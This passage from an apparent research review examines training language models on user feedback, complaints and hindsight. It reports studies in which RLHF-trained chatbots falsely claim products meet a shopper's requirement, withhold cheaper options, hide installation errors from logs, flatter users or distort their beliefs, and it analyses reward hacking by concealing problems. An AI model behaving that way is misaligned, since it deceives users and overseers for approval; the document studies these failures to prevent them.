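| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on new answers to random requests already helped it a great deal. Choosing requests that drew complaints instead of random ones made little difference to Vicuna's WildBench score and lowered Mistral's. The last two rows show the effect of using the complaint's content, which raised both models' MT-Bench scores but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score by almost 5 points and Mistral's by 20. With LMSYS data, using the complaint again lowered both WildBench scores, but it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score and left Mistral's unchanged.

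Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Suppose a project manager asks for an email about a late delivery, then writes "make it shorter". GPT-4o-mini writes a short email, and the new model learns to produce it from the original request alone. The new model may then write short emails for everyone, including people who asked for a detailed explanation.

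### Do AI judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that the AI judges used to compare answers don't detect the benefit. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had the same large and small models revise each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. An automatic check tested whether each revision addressed the complaint. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then chose the better of the two revisions but was not shown the complaint.

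| Result on real conversations | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the problem with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Fixed the problem without it | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint, all cases | 33% | 35% |
| Same, when only that revision fixed the problem | 34% | 54% |

The large model fixed 70% of the problems just by trying again, so a developer who didn't compare against retries without complaints would greatly overestimate how much the complaints helped. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) likewise found that repeated attempts explain a large share of models' gains over several rounds of feedback. The complaints still helped both models substantially, but the judge usually preferred the revisions made without them.

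The experiment with planted errors is stronger evidence of bias in the judge, because the correct answer is known. In 205 cases, the large model fixed the error with feedback but not without it, and the judge chose the fixed answer in only 55% of them. The same kind of judge chose the original answer over the corrupted one at least 96% of the time when the planted error was almost the only difference. That test also included easier errors, but it suggests the judge can detect an error yet miss it when two answers differ in style as well. When models revised without feedback, a larger share of their changes were to style, such as tone and formatting.

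Judges also had more trouble with errors they couldn't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the correct one in 88% of cases where it had fixed the error without feedback, and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. If this pattern is general, AI judges will be least reliable on the errors where user feedback helps most.

These findings address only part of Liu and colleagues' case. The automatic check agreed well with human labels on the planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but on 63 real cases kappa was only 0.24. The figures of 34% and 54% depend on this check, because it selected the cases in which only one revision had supposedly worked.

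Suppose both of the large model's revisions fixed the problem in 700 of the 1,000 cases, and the check wrongly fails one good revision in ten. The check would then pass the revision made with feedback and fail the one made without it in about 63 cases, or 29% of the 215 cases behind the 34% figure. In those 63, the judge could reasonably prefer either answer. Even if it chose the revision made without feedback in all 63, it would have been right in only about 73 of the other 152 cases, or 48%. Errors of this size would explain some but not all of the judge's poor performance, though with a kappa of 0.24 the errors could be larger.

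The check also measured whether a revision did what one user wanted, which may not make the answer better for other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to address this by keeping only complaints that should change the answer for anyone asking the same question. A language model classified 47.9% of the complaints as meeting that standard, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. Liu and colleagues didn't filter their data this way, so perhaps half of their complaints were poor lessons for a general model. In that respect, the newer paper supports Liu and colleagues' view that raw feedback is noisy.

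Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but a model revising an answer can read the user's complaint, while a trained model has to predict what a new user will want. Judge bias can't easily explain why feedback helped Liu and colleagues' models on MT-Bench and hurt them on WildBench, since GPT-4 scored both. It might if GPT-4 overlooks more corrections on harder questions, but nobody has shown this for these models. The evidence that feedback helps a model revise an answer is therefore much better than the evidence that it helps train a model for everyone.

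### Newer training methods

Several newer methods train on users' reactions without needing a stronger model to write the answers. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on complaints because they are more common than praise. In WildFeedback, a dataset made from WildChat, about 12% of conversations contain dissatisfaction and 5% contain satisfaction. DRIFT uses the answer that drew a complaint as the worse answer in a preference pair. The model being trained writes the better answer, and it writes a new one each round so that these answers improve as the model does.

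After two rounds of DRIFT training on about 11,000 complaints, a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. A rival method that used praised answers as the preferred answer in each training pair lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9. With DRIFT, the smaller model kept improving until the fourth round, when it scored 52.5, then slipped to 51.2 in the fifth. On AlpacaEval, another test with an AI judge, its win rate rose by 9 points, but only by 3 after adjusting for answer length, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers. Wang, Li and colleagues found no increase in toxicity or in successful attempts to get around the safety rules.

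It is less clear that users' dissatisfaction is what makes DRIFT work. Hiding the complaint from the model while it wrote the better answer made little difference. The method also worked about as well on a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, had scored the answers. The rejected answers in WildFeedback came from older versions of ChatGPT, so the new models may have benefited from learning to avoid an older model's habits. Comparing the rejected answers with equally old answers that nobody complained about would help to settle this, but the main experiments don't include that comparison.

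*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* presents a method that learns directly from the next message, without anyone writing a better answer. The model calculates how likely each token in its answer was, then recalculates with the user's next message $o$ in view:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is a token, $y_{<i}$ is the text before it and $x$ is the conversation so far. If adding the user's complaint to the model's context lowers a token's probability from 50% to 10%, $A_i$ is about −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. When a user asks for a more formal email, informal words such as "Hey" get strongly negative values. If the user changes the subject, the values stay close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the message. The method relies on the model interpreting the user's message correctly.

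The method slightly improved an 8-billion-parameter model on every benchmark in the main test. Training on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations raised its score from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Both tests have fixed criteria, so these gains don't depend on an AI judge's preferences. Training on random WildChat conversations instead halved the IFEval gain, eliminated the MMLU-Pro gain, and lowered the score for difficult math and coding requests from 14.0 to 13.4.

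Peng and colleagues used their corrected reward model to score new answers during training. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model. When they built all the preference pairs before training started, the average reached only 58.6. Much of the gain seems to come from the reward model's ability to keep scoring the assistant's latest answers, whereas the original users reacted only to old ones.

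The benefit of training on user corrections seems to depend heavily on filtering. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Llama model rewrote its own answers using the user's feedback and then trained on the results. Its win rate in a test based on real users' histories rose by 23 points when a reward model filtered out poor rewrites, but by less than 3 without the filter. The feedback itself also seems to help, because the win rate was 52% after training on rewrites that used it and 46% after training on answers written from scratch. In a separate, small comparison that didn't rely on an AI judge, ten people preferred the feedback-trained model's answers to the original model's 73% of the time.

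Almost all of these results come from benchmarks, and few show what happens when a company trains a deployed assistant this way, although Cursor has reported gains in its own product.

### Gains for one user and for everyone

A correction that suits the user who wrote it can be wrong for most others. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* summarized the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. Half wanted long, informative answers and 36% wanted concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted beginner-friendly ones. Training a model's default behavior on all users' corrections will tend to favor the majority, or the users who correct it most.

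The same paper compared two versions of a reward model, one of which could see a summary of the user's past conversations. Training with that summary raised the model's win rate for personalization from 53% to 61%. The results were almost identical on two general benchmarks that don't involve particular users (77.9 against 77.0, and 64.3 against 64.4).

Gains for one user can be much larger and faster than gains for everyone. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a model learned from a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. Its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that their agent adjusted to individual simulated users in about ten sessions. Real people would probably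 be harder to learn from.

Rapid adaptation also makes an assistant easier to manipulate. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* warns that its method can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to make the model unsafe. Such an attempt mainly affects one user's assistant if each user has a separate copy, but it could affect everyone if they share one model.

Developers therefore need to decide how widely each correction should apply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits every message into parts and sorts them with a test. Let $\mathcal{V}(x)$ be all the answers that fully satisfy request $x$, and $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ those that also satisfy correction $c$. If the two sets are the same, every good answer must meet the correction, so the correction should change the model's default behavior. If only some good answers meet it, the model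 should apply it only where it fits. The method doesn't update the model on unclear or unrelated parts.

Suppose the manager writes, "The date is wrong, make it friendlier, and what's the weather tomorrow?" The date is an error for anyone who made that request, while friendliness is one of several reasonable choices and the weather is a new request. Li and colleagues train one set of extra weights on errors like the date. They train a second set to determine, from a request and a draft answer, whether a refinement such as friendliness is worth adding. The second set receives no information about who the user is, so it can learn that a certain kind of email should be friendlier, but not that this manager likes friendly emails.

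### When users thank an assistant that failed

Mistakes in reading feedback can build up when a model trains on it every day. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations, some covering a year. In each, a small model worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In some simulations, the judge was a second model that read the user's reaction. One version of this judge mistook polite remarks, such as "thanks for trying", for approval. Three of the five shopping assistants that learned from it collapsed after the first night's training.

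An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five assistants performed about as well as assistants trained on true outcomes. They then declined, even though their lessons still contained few mistakes, perhaps because there were too few lessons. Across 97 two-week shopping simulations, assistants whose lessons included a larger share of failures generally ended up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81).

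The shoppers in these simulations knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp also tested customer-service tasks in which the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database, so the customer couldn't tell whether the agent had made the change it promised. The reader model interpreted these customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

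## Regret that comes after the conversation

Many of Kongsilp's simulated customers would presumably have been less grateful if someone had asked them again a week later, when the promised change still hadn't gone through. When people rate an assistant right after a conversation, they are partly predicting how things will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Later feedback depends less on predictions, but it arrives slowly, other events affect it, and people can regret good advice as well as bad.

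### Foresight and hindsight

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot that tells the shopper this leaves them with nothing to buy. It would probably get a better rating by falsely claiming that two of them qualify, at least if the shopper rates it before the television arrives.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that standard RLHF can reward false claims of this kind. They define the foresight value of a conversation as the benefit that the user expects from it:

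$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation. The function $b$ gives the user's beliefs about the world, and $U$ is the total benefit they can expect from then on. The hindsight value replaces the user's beliefs with a separate prediction:

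$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

$P$ comes from a world model, which predicts the state of the world from information $w$ that excludes the conversation. The user's state of mind still appears in $U$, because people's beliefs determine what they buy.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. After the false claim, the shopper is 95% sure the television has 8K resolution, so the purchase has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. Its hindsight value is −1, because the television doesn't have 8K. The honest answer leads to no purchase, so it is worth 0 either way. Immediate feedback therefore favors the lie. Hindsight feedback, which someone gives after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them, favors the honest answer.

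The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K resolution, the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, still less than 0. A large enough error would reverse the ranking, but the assistant can't cause one by making false claims, because the world model never receives them as input.

### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated shop. Each shopper had one essential requirement and a choice of three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and served as the world model.

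With immediate feedback, the simulated shopper compared two conversations and picked the better one. With hindsight feedback, it made this comparison after choosing whether to buy and learning whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call training on these later judgements Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). In most of their tests, the shopper had "partial hindsight", meaning it learned only about the product it had bought.

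To check that the simulated shopper behaved like a person, they had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios. The model agreed with the majority about which shop was better in all 10, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

They scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scored 0.77. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that keeps scoring the model's new answers during training.

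| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight with a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

After PPO with immediate feedback, shoppers were almost as satisfied as the scale allows, but their average utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of them must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it gave the model more chances to learn which claims shoppers liked. Partial hindsight made the average utility positive, even when the chatbot's own small model was used as the world model.

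The training covered only shopping, but it seems to have affected the models' honesty elsewhere too. On a test of recognizing made-up answers, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

### When buyers could return the item

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Half of them used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The researchers used these returns to measure regret.

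| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen practically no difference between the chatbots. With about 100 people in each group, the gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, and it slightly favors the chatbot that led to nearly three times as much regret.

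Immediate ratings were sometimes useful. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, those who gave higher ratings at the time also tended to make better purchases, but there was no significant link for the other chatbot. This makes sense because people can predict an outcome reasonably well if the information they receive is true. A developer therefore can't assume that ratings that were informative about one model will stay informative after training.

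The study is good evidence that people can be satisfied at first and regret their choice later, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The participants were shopping for products they didn't need with money that wasn't theirs, and they learned the outcome within minutes. They could return an item with one click, whereas real buyers have to pack it up and send it back, so by the threshold rule some would keep a disappointing purchase. Because the researchers measured regret by returns, the study also can't show how much regret a log of returns would miss.

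### What users approve of in real conversations

The best evidence from actual users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for conversations in which Claude could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded belief that the government is watching them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a breakup message that the user sends word for word.

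Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the severity of each risk. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Evidence that the harm had actually happened was rarer. About 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 0.018% (roughly 270) contained signs that a user had acted against their own values or judgement because of Claude. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

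To learn what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Across the whole sample, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

| What the conversation contained | Approval compared with the average |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
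| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a moral judgement they later disowned | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted on Claude's influence and regretted it | Much lower |

The low approval is partly built into the categories, so it is weak evidence that users like this kind of advice until they act on it. A conversation counted as a harmful action only if the user had acted because of Claude and also expressed regret or resentment, or recognized that the action didn't reflect their own judgement. The rule for moral judgements was similar. Someone who followed Claude's advice and was happy with the result would not have counted. Unsurprisingly, people who complain about an outcome in a conversation also tend to rate the conversation badly.

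The definition of false beliefs didn't require regret. A user could count by saying, for example, that Claude had opened their eyes, so the definition may favor approval in this case. Most of these users still held the belief and didn't regret it. The higher approval is nonetheless a serious problem for a developer who trains on ratings, because the people whose beliefs Claude had distorted generally didn't complain.

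The higher approval for risky conversations is more informative, because the definitions of risk didn't depend on whether users were pleased. The pattern also held across topics, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships than for ones about code don't fully explain it. But the data are observational. Users rated whole conversations and never saw a less risky alternative, and people who ask for reassurance may give more thumbs-ups whatever answer they get. Anthropic also warns that the people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

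Ratings that favor risky answers don't necessarily make the trained model give more of them. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial requests, then used one of Anthropic's standard preference models, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best. Choosing from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen answer was disempowering, so the preference model neither strongly favored such answers nor filtered them out.

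Developers can also target the problem without waiting for users to regret anything. Anthropic later found that Claude was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations where people sought guidance. The company created artificial training examples based on the situations where this happened most. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

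### How long to wait

A developer who wants to learn from later reversals has to choose an observation window, the time after an output during which reversals count. As with merged code, a longer window catches more regret but also more unrelated reversals.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program, and 10 of them contain a fault that someone will eventually revert, after 10 days on average. People also revert changes for unrelated reasons, such as a cancelled feature, at a steady rate of one per 1,000 changes per day. If the delays follow the usual exponential curve, the number of faulty changes that people revert within $W$ days is

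$$10\,(1 - e^{-W/10})$$

| Observation window | Faulty changes reverted | Unrelated reverts | Share of reverts due to a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 7 days | 5.0 | 0.7 | 88% |
| 30 days | 9.5 | 3.0 | 76% |
| 90 days | 10.0 | 9.0 | 53% |

With a one-day window, nearly every reverted change is faulty, but so are nine of the 99 changes that people kept, and the developer would treat those nine as good examples. With a 90-day window, almost none of the kept changes are faulty, but almost half the reverts happen for unrelated reasons. After about 23 days, each extra day adds more unrelated reverts than reverts of faulty changes.

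The right window therefore depends on how quickly people notice faults and how often they reverse things for other reasons, both of which vary by task. A user might notice the wrong tone in an email within seconds but a bad pension choice only after 20 years. Unrelated reversals are probably a serious problem in programming, since most of the later changes that Rahman and colleagues studied didn't fix a defect.

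Waiting also slows training. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) describes this problem in online advertising, where people may buy days after clicking an ad. If an advertiser waits two weeks to label each click, it has no labels for the last two weeks, and its campaigns may have changed since then. If it uses recent clicks anyway, it will label some people who are about to buy as non-buyers. An AI developer that waits 60 days but replaces its model every six weeks would never have complete labels for the model in use.

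Online shops have found ways to use recent data without ignoring late reversals. Luo, Xv and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, studied purchases and refunds on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping app. Refunds can come weeks after a purchase, but the share of clicks that lead to a purchase that isn't refunded changes from hour to hour. Their method starts a separate observation window for refunds once someone buys. It treats the purchase as kept if no refund arrives by the end of that window, then adds a corrected example if one arrives later. It also reweights the examples to allow for refunds that haven't happened yet.

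Luo and colleagues also found that it helps to predict purchases and refunds separately:

$$P(\text{bought and kept}) = P(\text{bought}) \times \big(1 - P(\text{refund} \mid \text{bought})\big)$$

In a simple comparison, a model that predicted lasting purchases directly overestimated them by about 24%, while one that predicted purchases and changes of mind separately overestimated them by about 4%. This is possibly because the direct model couldn't distinguish people who never bought from people who bought and changed their minds. Similarly, an AI developer should probably separate suggestions that programmers reject immediately from those they accept and revert a month later, because an immediate rejection might point to an obvious fault and a later revert to a hidden one.

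The timing of a reversal may also be informative. Taobao users with high refund rates tended to request refunds sooner. Luo and colleagues suggest that these users may have been disappointed immediately or may have been covered by automated return policies. A developer who treated every fast refund as a sign of strong regret would misread any that were automatic.

Another approach is to predict the later outcome from early signs. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) did this for Spotify's podcast recommendations, to find shows that people would keep listening to over 60 days. They trained a model on complete listening histories for older shows. For a new show, the model predicts the 60-day result from the days so far, estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and updates both as more data arrive. This worked better than relying only on early signals or waiting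 for the full result, and Spotify now uses the method.

Regret about an assistant's advice would probably be harder to predict than regret about a podcast, because a podcast listener provides new evidence every day, while someone who chose a bad pension may provide none for years. Predictions based on earlier models could also be too optimistic if a new model's faults take longer to surface, whether by accident or because training has taught it to conceal them.

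Simulation avoids the wait altogether, and Liang and colleagues prove that simulating further ahead makes hindsight feedback more accurate. If a benefit one step further into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much, then stopping after $N$ steps can change the measured difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and benefits range from 0 to 1, the largest possible error falls from 9 with no hindsight to 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.4 after 30. But this bound covers only what the evaluator misses by stopping early. It assumes that everything the evaluator does see is relevant, which isn't true of a long record of someone's real life.

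### Sound decisions with bad luck

Even with a perfect observation window, regret may not be the right thing to measure. People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what anyone could have known at the time, which psychologists call outcome bias.

Suppose the project manager needs a part by Friday. Her assistant recommends a courier that delivers on time 95% of the time over one that costs the same and delivers on time 80% of the time. This is good advice, but in 5 cases out of 100 the part will be late. In 4 of those 5, the other courier would have been on time, assuming their delays are unrelated. If the manager regrets her choice in one of these cases, she is right that the other courier would have been better, but that doesn't mean the assistant should have recommended it.

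Bad luck of this kind tends to cancel out over many decisions, like other random errors. If managers regret every late delivery, they will regret choosing the better courier 5% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time, so training will still favor the better one. Regret can mislead training when a good decision usually leads to a small loss and only occasionally prevents a large one.

Suppose 100 people each have a 2% chance of losing $10,000, and insurance against the loss costs $100 each. Without insurance they can expect to lose $20,000 between them, and with it they pay $10,000, so the assistant should recommend it. But if they all bought it and judged the advice only by the outcome, the 98 who never made a claim would regret buying it, whereas only 2 would have regretted going without. Most people are more reasonable than that, but even if only a tenth of those 98 regretted it,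 that would be about 10 regrets against 2. An assistant trained to minimize the number of regrets would learn to advise against insurance.

Measuring the size of each regret would solve this problem. The 98 people who bought insurance they didn't need are each $100 worse off, or $9,800 in total. The 2 who needed insurance but didn't have it are each $9,900 worse off, or $19,800 in total. Total regret is therefore $10,000 lower with insurance, which is the amount it saves the group. But a return or a cancelled policy counts once regardless of the size of the loss, so a developer would have to find out the amounts some other way.

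The simulated shop largely avoided these difficulties. The chatbot could see the list of features, so when a customer bought an unsuitable product after a false claim, the chatbot was at fault, not bad luck. RLHS has therefore been tested mainly where regret is a reliable guide. It could probably handle luck better than real feedback does, because a world model can simulate the same decision many times, whereas the manager sees only one delivery. The evaluator would have to judge the average result, though, rather than a single simulated outcome.

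### Memory and changed minds

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that we could have seen it coming. Suppose the assistant tells a manager that a supplier has a 20% chance of missing a deadline, and she goes ahead with the plan. If the supplier is late, the risk may seem obvious to her afterwards, and she may blame the assistant for not arguing against the plan. But if the assistant gives 100 forecasts like this and 20 of the suppliers are late, its forecasts were accurate. Training on complaints about those 20 would teach it to exaggerate risks.

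This could also affect simulated hindsight, because the evaluator learns the outcome before judging the advice. A developer could ask evaluators to judge whether the advice was reasonable given what the assistant knew, but people find it hard to ignore an outcome they already know.

Zeelenberg and Pieters argue that people who can't undo a decision may talk themselves out of regretting it. This can make surveys of regret misleading. Suppose two assistants each help 10 people buy something unsuitable, but only one recommends shops that accept returns. All 10 of its users return their purchases and report regret. Of the other assistant's users, 4 convince themselves that they like what they bought, so only 6 report regret, and that assistant scores better in the survey even though it left its users worse off.

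Some people regret a choice because their preferences have changed. Someone might ask for help choosing a piano, enjoy it for a year, and then lose interest. They may regret the expense, even though the assistant gave them good advice for what they wanted at the time. Penalizing the assistant for failing to predict this would be unfair, unless there were signs that the interest wouldn't last.

Cases where the assistant changed the preference are harder to handle. If an assistant persuades someone to care more about salary than about interesting work, that person may later be pleased with a job they would once have found miserable. They might have learned something about themselves, or the assistant might have replaced their values with its own. Sharma and colleagues try to separate these cases by whether the person later disowns the new value. This test works for people who later feel that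 the assistant talked them into it. But the more completely an assistant changes someone's values, the less likely that person is to disown the new ones, so under this test the most successful manipulation would look the same as learning.

### Harm that the user never discovers

People can't regret a loss they don't know about. Liang and colleagues give an example from their own method, in which a shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have adjustable racks, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot, trained on partial hindsight, says that only the $950 model has them. The shopper buys it and has no complaint, because the racks adjust and the shopper doesn't know that the cheaper model's do too.

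The shopper has paid $180 more than necessary, but partial hindsight reveals only whether the purchased dishwasher is suitable. Training with partial hindsight discourages the chatbot from lying about the product the customer buys, but can still reward it for withholding information about the others. Giving the evaluator full information about every product would fix this in a simulation. A developer could similarly show real buyers the alternatives afterwards, but Petrova and colleagues' betting experiments suggest that seeing a better option can itself increase regret.

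In many real decisions, nobody knows what the alternatives would have led to. A patient who recovers slowly, for example, can't tell whether another treatment would have worked faster. In the simulated shop, the utility score shows the shopper's $180 loss because it compares the price paid with the cheapest suitable product. A log of returns doesn't include this comparison, so the purchase would count as a success.

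## How training can hide regret or talk users out of it

A bad outcome leads to a reversal only if the user notices it, wants it reversed and goes through with reversing it. The shopper who overpaid for a dishwasher never noticed, so there was nothing to return. Leaving false alarms aside, the reversal rate is the product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{reversal}) = b \times n \times w \times c$$

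Here $b$ is the chance that an outcome is bad, $n$ the chance that the user notices a bad outcome, $w$ the chance that a user who notices wants it reversed, and $c$ the chance that a user who wants it reversed carries out the reversal.

Suppose these are 0.20, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, which gives a reversal rate of 0.1008, or about 10%. If a developer rewards an assistant for causing fewer reversals, halving any one of the four factors earns the same reward, but only halving $b$ prevents any bad outcomes.

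| Effect of training | Bad outcomes per 100 | Reversals | Bad outcomes left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Half as many outcomes are bad | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Users notice half as many | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Users want to reverse half as many | 20 | 5 | 15 |

In the last two rows, users are worse off than with no training, because they no longer make five corrections they would have made before.

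Raising a reward in a way its designers didn't intend is called reward hacking. One form of it, which we can call signal suppression, is lowering the number of reversals without lowering the regret behind them. A model can do this by concealing problems, which lowers $n$, or by persuading users to accept them, which lowers $w$. It can also act in ways that are hard to undo, or avoid acting at all. This can happen without the model intending it, because training makes outputs that people undid less likely and outputs that they kept more likely, whatever the reason. Lowering $b$ takes better work, while lowering $n$ may only take leaving one sentence out of a report, so training may well lower $n$ first.

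### Evaluators who see only part of the work

An agent reads web pages, runs commands and receives error messages, and its user often sees only a short report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in this situation. Let $s$ be what really happened, $o$ the part of it that the person saw, and $G$ the true value of what happened. The person has beliefs $B$ about what might have happened, given what they saw, so to them the work appears to be worth

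$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\big[G(s')\big]$$

With enough comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may not have the highest average true value, $J$. The gap between the two is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

where $\bar E^{+}$ is how much people overestimate the policy's work on average, and $\bar E^{-}$ is how much they underestimate it.

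The main theorem follows almost directly. Suppose the policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the truly best policy. The gap between its $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ is then larger, so people must overestimate its work more than the best policy's, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better by making people overestimate its work more, and overjustification when it does worse work while making people underestimate it less.

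In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because it's harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the user thinks there's a 10% chance that the agent hid an error and a 90% chance that it never tried.

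| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but with these numbers, training on the user's judgements favors hiding them unless the user is more than 80% sure that an empty log means a hidden error. Few people are that suspicious. In a small simulation of the task, Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

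Overjustification is less sinister but still wasteful. An agent might produce a long log that the user would prefer not to read, in case the user suspects that it did nothing. An assistant trained on reversals might similarly pad its reports to stop people from undoing good work, which would reduce mistaken reversals but take up more of its users' time.

The same argument applies to DPO, since DPO fits the model to the same judgements. But the theorem describes a policy trained perfectly on unlimited data, so it shows what behaviour the feedback rewards, not how much of that behaviour a real model will learn. It also assumes that people don't know exactly how the agent behaves. Someone who knew this and reasoned perfectly about it would not be fooled on average.

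A developer could try to correct for what users can't see. When Lang and colleagues built the user's beliefs into the training method, training found the best policy in three of four small test cases, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. Ordinary training found it in none. The correction requires knowing what each user believes, and even that may not be enough. For example, when an agent installs software successfully, the user sees the same result whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the developer can't fully learn from the user's feedback how much they would mind the hiding.

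### More convincing but not more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. One was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answers, and the other was to write programs. For the question task, they tried one reward model trained for that task and another trained on general preferences. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

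| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
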